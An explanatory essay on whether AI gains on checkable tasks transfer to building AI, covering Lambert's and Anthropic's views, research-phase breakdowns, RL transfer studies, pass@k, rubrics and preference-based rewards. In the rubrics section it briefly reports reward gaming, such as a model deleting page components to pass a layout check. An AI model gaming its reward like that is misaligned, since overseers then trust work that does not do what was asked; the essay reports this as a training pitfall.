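# Whether AI that improves at narrow tasks becomes better at building AI

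## What is being asked, and what building an AI model involves

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models, and now use their existing models to help build the next. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

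Many people expect this help to grow until AI can do the whole job. They reason that models are getting better at many tasks and that building an AI model consists of tasks, so models will get better at building AI. If they get good enough, the result is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model builds a better one, which is then better at building the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He based this estimate on the trend, which he expects to speed up if anything.

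Hardly anyone disputes that models are improving. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Clark cite SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in real software. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. The weak point is the word "tasks", because the conclusion follows only if models are improving at the tasks that slow down the building of AI, or if improvement at other tasks spreads to those.

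### Lambert's three claims and Anthropic's answer

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, disputes this step of the inference in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He expects AI to take over much of the engineering, then the routine part of model research, such as choosing settings, running minor experiments and even making some decisions about a model's architecture. His doubt about what comes after that rests on three claims, which need separate treatment.

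One is about transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. Companies train a model in two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting text. Engineers track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant, or into an agent, which uses tools and acts over many steps. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. This method suits verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and reliably, usually with a program that runs the model's code or compares its answer with the right one.

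Lambert accepts that reinforcement learning raises scores on the tasks used in training, but he calls it "a big leap" from there to models that are better at designing experiments and building themselves. He has a similar worry about pretraining, where loss keeps falling with scale but nobody knows whether the lower loss will make models more valuable to users. His claim about reinforcement learning covers only skills that models pick up as a by-product of training on other tasks. A company could instead try to train research skill directly, but it would then need research tasks with scores it could trust, which is a different problem from transfer.

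Lambert also thinks writing quality has saturated, meaning that further training or newer models no longer raise a measured score by much. He attributes this to readers' conflicting preferences. The same prose can seem vivid to one reader and overwrought to another, so a change that pleases the first lowers the score the second gives. SWE-bench scores, by contrast, flattened because models had few problems left to solve. He offers no measurements for his claim about writing, and he uses it mainly as a comparison.

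Lambert's most important claim for AI research is that progress there will also flatten, because "the search space and optimization target is too wide". The search space is everything a researcher could try. The target is wide because a good model has to do well on many measures at once, and Lambert considers balancing them a very different skill from raising one number. The best researchers, in his account, make many ideas work together. He reckons that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, particularly if the model is not to get worse at everything else. He cites the precedent of AutoML, a family of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically, which caused great excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to displace the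 top researchers any time soon.

Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. If measured writing quality started rising again, Lambert's argument about research would be unaffected, because he gives a different reason for research levelling off and says its ceiling is very high. However, he does not say at what level research would plateau. A plateau well above the best human researchers would fit his wording but make his forecast wrong. He forecasts "lossy" self-improvement, in which models become central to AI development but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. Some of this friction is organisational, such as limits on how many agents one person can usefully direct and competition within a company for computing power.

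Favaro and Clark work at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research body on the effects of AI. They address the same objection, that humans still choose which problems to work on and this may be the work that matters. They give two answers. The cautious one is that choosing problems matters less than people think. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and models are already good at that kind of work. So even if models never acquire judgement, each person who has it can direct far more research than before, and the gains compound.

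Favaro and Clark's bolder answer is that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Research judgement, often called research taste, is skill at choosing problems and experiments, interpreting results and abandoning dead ends. They point out that models once could not explain why a joke was funny, work out what another person believes, or solve linguistic riddles, and now can. But they call it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can produce research judgement. One of the futures they describe, which they think unlikely, is a stall in which judgement does not come from more data and computing power.

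The jokes and riddles are weaker evidence than they seem. They were chosen after models had already learned to handle them, and a person can check an explanation of a joke within a minute, whereas nobody can check that quickly whether a team picked the right line of research. But Lambert, like the other side, offers only a forecast, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect AI to do most of the execution. They disagree about whether AI will also acquire judgement, and about how much of the progress in AI has to wait until it does.

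### One change to a training recipe, from idea to model

How much has to wait depends on what the work consists of. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho listed more than sixty tasks done at frontier AI companies and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They considered sorting by stage of training instead, but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur in every stage. The title refers to O\*NET, the database in which American economists look up what each occupation does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the same six phases to classify what the company's researchers ask agents to do.

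Suppose a company's model solves programming problems well but writes tediously long answers, and someone suggests penalizing length during reinforcement learning.

The team has to decide how to spend its next two weeks of computing time. It could test the length penalty, or it could try harder practice problems, cleaner data, a longer training run, or something nobody has thought of yet. It picks the length penalty, but has no quick way to check that choice. A good result will show that the penalty worked, but not whether another option would have worked better, because nobody tried the others.

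**Design.** Someone has to turn the suggestion into a formula and a plan. Suppose the model's reward is *r* = *c* − *λL*, where *c* is 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if not, *L* is the length of the attempt in thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and *λ* is the penalty per thousand tokens. With *λ* at 0.01, a correct solution of 20,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.8. With *λ* at 0.06, the same solution gets −0.2, while giving up at once gets about 0, so training would push the model to abandon hard problems. A careful designer would notice this before training begins. The plan also has to settle which values of *λ* to try, how large a model to use, and what else to measure in case something gets worse. A program can check the arithmetic, but not whether the experiment will settle the question.

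**Build.** An engineer or an agent writes the code and prepares the practice problems. Most of this work can be checked by running the code and its tests. But if the code mistakenly penalizes the model for the length of the question as well as the answer, the tests will catch the error only if someone thought to write one for it.

**Run.** The team starts training on small models. Epoch AI includes three kinds of work in this stage: monitoring runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the finished model available to users. Much of this work has a clear result, such as whether a crashed run restarts. Judging whether an odd bump in the reward curve is harmless takes more experience.

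**Analyse.** The results show that solutions are 30% shorter, the share of problems solved has fallen from 62% to 61%, and the model has become curt when people ask about their health. With enough repeated runs, a program can calculate whether the one-point drop is more than chance. That calculation doesn't show whether shorter solutions are worth the lower accuracy and the curt replies. No one yet knows whether the effect holds in a model a hundred times larger, and the sure way to find out is to pay for the larger run.

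**Communicate.** Someone writes up the finding for the people who choose what goes into the company's main training run. A reader can check the figures against the logs, but can't check in the same way whether the write-up gives the health answers the prominence they deserve. The work then returns to the decide phase, with much more money at stake. The options are to adopt the change, test it further or drop it.

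Quick, reliable checks are therefore available mostly for building and running, and for some of the arithmetic in analysis. The steps without them call for research judgement. Models can still fail at tasks with a clear pass mark, however. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported uneven performance across kinds of work. Software for inference, which means running a finished model, is about as easy to check as anything in AI research. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar, reported that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, while handling 79% of checks on training runs.

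The phases also depend on one another. OpenAI says capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and warns that a failure at any of them can constrain the whole loop. As a rough illustration, if each of the six phases succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed together about 53% of the time. If five always succeeded and the sixth succeeded 30% of the time, all six would succeed together 30% of the time, and no further gain on the five could raise that. Retries that take little time or compute help, but only where someone can tell that an attempt has failed, which again favours the phases with quick checks.

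OpenAI reported that its researchers' use of agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents produced. That fits the idea that judgement is lagging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program. Planning might still be a small share of agents' output even if they made every important choice in building a model.

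### Speeding people up, running set experiments, setting the direction

"AI is building AI" can describe at least three different situations, and evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

In the mildest case, AI speeds up human researchers, who pick the problem, divide the work and hand pieces of it to agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise, as one would expect if execution had become easier to get and judgement had not. Hours of agent work are an input, so they do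 not show how much better the next model is.

At a more advanced stage, people set the question and the measure of success, and AI runs the experiments on its own. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, in the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

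Clark's forecast requires AI to set the direction, choosing which questions are worth asking and which experiments would answer them. OpenAI says people there still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The line between setting the direction and running set experiments is blurred, since an agent with a fixed goal may have a lot of freedom in how to reach it. Favaro and Clark describe a safety project in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and agents designed every experiment.

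One widely quoted figure shows how easily these situations can be confused. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appears to use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Pistillo and colleagues cite the rise as an early sign that companies are handing over high-level decisions. But leading a task in the build phase means, at most, carrying out an experiment the AI was given. Only in the decide phase, and for some tasks in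 the design phase, would it mean that AI had begun to set the direction. The estimate gives a single percentage for all the work, so it cannot show which tasks Claude led.

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish setting the direction from authorisation, which is the approval of steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive pretraining run or releasing a model. A company decides who has the power to authorise. It can leave that power with its chief scientist however good its models' judgement becomes, or, if it is in a hurry, hand it to a model whose judgement is still poor. Who approves a training run is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could have chosen the right one.

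## How training on checkable tasks affects other abilities

Researchers can test Lambert's doubt about transfer by training a model on one kind of task, keeping everything else the same, and comparing its scores on another kind before and after. The results they should expect depend on what the training changes, which is easiest to see in a single update.

### One update, step by step

Take a competition maths problem with a known answer. The model writes several attempts at it, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the right one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two of the eight are right, so the average reward is 0.25. The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the average:

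*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *s*

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, *r̄* is the average, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards vary (0.43 in this case). The result, *Aᵢ*, is called the advantage. It comes to about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The procedure uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes:

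change in *θ* = *η* × average of [*Aᵢ* × ∇ log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*)]

The parameters are *θ*, and *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes attempt *yᵢ* when given problem *x*. The term ∇ log *π* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make that attempt more likely, and *η* sets the size of the step. The procedure makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average attempts less likely. This method is called a policy gradient, where the policy is how the model chooses what to do. Working systems add refinements, such as a limit on how much one update can change the model.

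If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model has the most to learn from these problems. Even when the model can sometimes solve a problem, all eight attempts often fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that if each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight give no signal. At a 5% success rate, the figure is 66%.

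Because the program scores only the final answer, training reinforces every word in a correct attempt equally, whether it helped or not. Irrelevant remarks appear about as often in wrong attempts as in correct ones, so the effects on them roughly cancel over thousands of problems. Whatever is more common in correct attempts is strengthened. This includes knowledge of the subject, such as which theorem suits which problem, and general habits, such as planning before calculating, substituting the answer back into the equation, and returning to the last sound step when a line of work fails. Any transfer to other tasks should come from the habits, since a habit of checking might help with debugging code but a theorem about triangles would not.

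The update is also better suited to teaching habits than facts, because it can only change the probability of text the model already writes occasionally, and a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, says this kind of practice requires that the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. A maths problem meets all three conditions, but deciding how to use a team's next two weeks of computing time meets none of them well. For example, eight attempts would take sixteen weeks of computing time.

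### What spreads from mathematics and code

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in two ways. One copy learned by imitation, practising to reproduce correct worked solutions from a larger model. The other went through reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for right final answers. The team then tested both copies on subjects that neither had practised. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

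| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

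Imitation improved competition mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it made the model worse at programming and following instructions. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself and so changes it less. Huan and colleagues also looked at which words changed most in probability. After reinforcement learning these were mainly logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while after imitation they included many words irrelevant to the task. This roughly fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthened habits of reasoning.

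The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues divide the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for other kinds of reasoning. By their published scores, however, more than four-fifths of the gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where the model scored only 10.7% before training. A very low starting score can mean that a model ignores the required answer format, in which case some of the apparent transfer is only learning the format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a base model that scored 13% on 500 maths problems, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Imitation taught it the template and brought the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this later gain is better evidence of transfer.

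Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at picking programs, but training on programs did little to improve how well they picked mathematics solutions. The paper attributes the weaker results from code partly to unreliable marking, because a buggy program can pass a short list of tests.

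These are all transfers from one checkable subject to another, or to tests with a right answer, while Lambert's question is about work that has no right answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that question. They gave copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the same amount of reinforcement learning and varied only the training questions and the source of the reward. Some copies were trained on mathematics, and a program checked their answers. Others were trained on open-ended conversation, and their replies were scored by a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between responses to predict which response people would prefer.

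Training on mathematics also improved conversation. The score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares replies, rose from 4.3% to 29.9% with mathematics training, but to 61.2% with conversation training. More checkable questions would probably not have closed the gap, since a model that another team trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

More surprisingly, transfer also occurred in the reverse direction. Practising conversation, which has no right answers, raised the score on the 500 maths problems from 71.6% to 79.2%, while practising maths raised it to 79.8%. Each kind of practice also improved programming by about 24 points. Since such different training produced nearly the same gains, the model probably improved mostly in how it approaches problems, using knowledge it already had. This is encouraging for transfer in general, but it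 gives little reason to think that checkable tasks are especially good at producing it.

The same pattern appears in agents that do long tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tested. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 real software problems, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On SWE-Marathon, which has projects that take an agent hours and are unlike the training tasks, it improved from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20.

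Before training, most of the model's failures on one benchmark were near misses, and the typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model was more careful. When it was asked to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no reference program to compare against, it first wrote one that packs them so that it could make its own test files. The training tasks included nothing about compression. But Mehta and colleagues chose such examples from tasks that the model solved only after training, so the examples illustrate successful attempts and do not show how often the model took this kind of care.

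*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between less similar subjects. The researchers trained another model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, but no programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The paper describes the link between long, branching tasks and better habits as a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare against training on simpler tasks. Both teams work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and has an interest in their value. Programs graded both the office work and the software, so the experiment shows transfer only between subjects where work can be checked reliably.

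### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. One way to tell is to allow many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts (its pass@128). Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes the first attempt 30 times as likely to succeed but raises pass@128 only from about 92% to almost 100%.

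In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts, leading by about nine points at 128 attempts on one maths benchmark. Training had made the models favour approaches that usually worked and use rarer ones less, even though some problems needed them. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the original model's working on the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25.

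Later work has made the conclusion less general. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on more problems of that length improved first attempts but did not change pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could do reliably, raised pass@128 too, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains still depended on what pretraining had covered. When the problems were put in a setting that was rare in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% of the data and worked if it made up 1%.

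*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a stronger result, in which training in stages took a model to a perfect score on a family of puzzles. Cai and colleagues used a teacher's worked solutions to help models with problems on which every attempt failed. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it could not solve in 256, showed it the teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the untrained versions, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A company with the best model in the world has no stronger model to use as a teacher, but it can pay experts to write solutions.

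Making a model more reliable at something it can already sometimes do matters more when the task has no check. If a task has one, a company can generate 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so even a rare success is useful. Nobody can pick the best of 256 research plans that way, so the first answer matters most, and training that only made good judgement more reliable would be very valuable. The difficulty is that the model must already show good judgement sometimes, and the training procedure must be able to detect when it does.

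### Why scores that rise together don't prove transfer

Frontier companies do not publish controlled experiments on their largest models, so the debate often turns to benchmark scores, which have risen on many subjects at once. Some organisations combine them into a single capability index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out how it did this for a group of maths benchmarks. The chance that a model gets a question right is

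*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Two units higher it succeeds 88% of the time, and two units lower 12%. Nobody measures ability or difficulty directly. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted chances fit the recorded results as closely as possible, so a model that answers hard questions gets a high *C*, and a question that only strong models answer gets a high *D*. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed two points on it, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its general index, which covers many subjects, uses the same two points. There Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162, with a 90% interval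 from 159 to 166.

A single index of ability can fit models' scores on many tasks very well even if training on one task does not improve performance on the others. Suppose a company trains its models separately on mathematics, programming and law, and practice in one has no effect on the others. Each new model will still be better at all three than the last, so one ability number per model will predict the scores well. Larger pretraining runs would also raise all three scores together. Only experiments that change the training in one subject and hold the rest fixed can show whether it improves the others.

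A single number also hides differences between a model's abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes how researchers can instead profile several of a model's abilities and use the profile to predict its results on unfamiliar work.

Epoch AI's comparison of four measures of progress gives some reason for caution about transfer. Three sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML, kept rising at the same steady rate as before. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained for such a restricted set-up. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes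 a change of pace hard to detect.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a lack of verifiability cannot be the reason, because a program scores the benchmark. If reinforcement learning on code had strengthened habits that help with every kind of code, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a short history, but it tests machine-learning work, so the result is stronger evidence against the view that gains in programming carry over to building AI.

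The evaluation non-profit METR has found larger gaps between domains. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it at a given success rate. In an essay on the limits of the method, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, mostly on software and research tasks. Horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for visual computer use, such as clicking the right things on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes the gap to causes such as poor perception. Verifiability seems a poor explanation here too, since a program can often check whether an agent has filled in a form correctly.

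### Whether hard-to-check tasks are improving too

A model can be worse at one kind of task than another and still be improving at both. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

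Todd's best evidence comes from philosophy and law. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, asked experts to score each one, and compared the models' scores with theirs. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if that trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. He quotes Ken Griffin, a hedge-fund chief executive, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January but four months later described agents that did weeks of work by finance PhDs in hours or days.

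The distinction between transfer and direct training is sound, and METR's gaps do not resolve it. Tripled spending on a tool is weak evidence of how fast it is improving, because spending can triple when the tool has just become good enough to buy. The benchmarks are stronger evidence of improvement, but not of transfer, because a company could have trained directly on legal work or on arguments that experts had scored. Todd's forecast does not depend on whether the gains came from transfer or direct training. The difference matters more for research judgement, because direct practice costs so much there.

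Todd makes exceptions for research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, which he thinks may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. The broad trend is therefore a poor guide to research taste, the ability that Lambert and Anthropic disagree about. There is also some discouraging evidence from METR, whose staff judged in November 2026 that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

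A score of zero can hide progress, however. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's test of twelve models released over three years, each asked to reproduce the same piece of research. Their attempts improved steadily, long before any would have counted as useful. The earliest were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable.

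### Rubrics and model judges

Todd attributes the broad improvement partly to models generalising and partly to verifiability being a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Companies can also make a task more checkable, commonly by having experts write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and rewarding the model for the fraction it meets. The criteria for a research plan might be that it includes a comparison group, fixes its measure of success in advance and estimates the cost. A program can check some criteria, and a language model can judge the others.

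Partial credit also helps with the problem of attempts that all fail. If none of eight attempts meets every criterion, the procedure can still prefer the one that meets nine out of twelve to the one that meets three. Mehta and colleagues used a version of this for software, with program-run tests as the criteria:

*R* = *G* × (new requirements met / all new requirements)

*G* is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0. Without *G*, a model could raise its reward by breaking old features to add new ones. Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, in which training a model on single messages, scored against expert rubrics, raised its score for following instructions over a whole conversation by 22.1 points.

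A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. In one of the Surge AI examples, the task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, while keeping everything on them visible. Before its extra training, the model eliminated the shifting partly by deleting two components of the page. A reward that measured only the shifting would have given this solution full marks.

Checking only the final answer has a related weakness, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. They could do so because they had generated the problems and knew every step in advance, but nobody knows the steps of a research problem beforehand.

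Model judges and reward models have their own biases. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the copies trained with a reward model wrote longer replies as their practice questions became more open-ended. Length didn't fully explain the conversation-trained copy's advantage, because on a second conversation test, Arena-Hard, it still scored 77.0% to the mathematics-trained copy's 62.8% after a correction for length and formatting. Using two smaller reward models lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to about 54% but slightly raised the Arena-Hard score. Language models also scored both tests, so the gains are in ratings given by other models.

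Research judgement is even harder to check. A judge can confirm that a plan has a comparison group, but not that the experiment is worth its computing time, because that depends on results that do not exist yet. A judge without research judgement will reward plans that merely look good to it. The LessWrong essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating all hard-to-verify work as one category. A reader commenting on it separates tasks that are expensive to verify from the rest, and expects AI to automate those much sooner. Some research decisions are in this expensive group. A company can find out whether a length penalty works by running the experiment, and can use the result as a reward if it is willing to pay for enough runs. Rewarding the choice of that experiment over others would cost far more, because the company would have to run the others too.

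## Why measured writing quality levels off

When no program can grade a piece of work, a company can show people two versions and ask which they prefer. Companies train models on these votes, and many scores for writing quality are based on them too. A score may therefore stop rising mainly because of how people vote, rather than because the writing has stopped improving.

### From votes to a reward

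A model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, engineers train a reward model to predict them. It gives each reply a single number, *r*, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted vote. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

*P*(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r₁* − *r₂*)))

The reward model predicts an even split in people's votes when two replies have equal scores, and predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring reply when the scores differ by 1. Once the reward model fits the votes, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

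Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose, 40% prefer ornate prose, and a model writes both equally well. A reward model trained on their choices would score plain prose about 0.41 higher, because a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) predicts a 60% vote. The gap would be the same if every reader chose plain prose 60% of the time, so it can't show that readers fall into two groups.

Training then exaggerates the majority's advantage. Under the usual penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the text's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to write plain and ornate prose equally often and *β* is 0.1, plain prose becomes about 58 times as likely as ornate, so the style that the 60% majority prefers makes up 98% of the output.

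If readers put style above everything else, plain prose still wins only 60% of the votes against good ornate prose. No single text can do better, because a style that pleases one camp loses the other, though a company that knew each reader's taste could please everyone by writing two texts. But a plain story good enough to win over a quarter of the ornate camp would get 70%, and it might get nearly every vote against a clumsier plain story. Disagreement about style slows the rise in a score, but the score stops rising only when the versions no longer differ in anything that readers agree about.

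Reducing preferences to one number causes other problems. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. Suppose three equal groups of readers rank stories A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes best by giving all three stories the same reward, so training favours none of them, even though every reader has firm preferences.

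### Three ceilings

A flat score for writing could reflect a limit in the score, in the judges or in the model's ability.

Lambert's explanation is that the score itself is the limit, because readers want incompatible things. If so, each reader would answer consistently when shown the same pair of texts twice, but readers would disagree with one another. Texts tailored to each reader would also win far more votes than any single text written for everyone.

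If the judges are limiting measured quality, the model already writes some better drafts, but the people or models marking them don't recognise them. They might choose haphazardly, or miss differences that careful experts agree on. Better judges would then get better writing from the same model by picking different drafts.

An ability ceiling would mean that the model can't write any better. Skilled judges would agree that its work falls short, even the best of hundreds of attempts would be little better than its usual work, and further training on good prose would hardly help. This ceiling would matter most for AI research because it would suggest that present methods cannot teach the skill.

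### Blind tests against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for novelists and poets. The writers and models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of excerpts without being told which was the AI's. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

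At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it extra training on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. The table shows the verdicts on writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writer. Agreement between readers is 0 if no better than chance and 1 if perfect.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
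|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, instructions only | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Odds ratio, after fine-tuning | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Agreement, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement, after fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The expert readers went from strongly preferring the human writers to choosing the AI's excerpt 58% of the time. So the poor early results on short passages did not come from a limit on what the AI could do. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared. Fine-tuning it and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author. How much an author had published made little difference.

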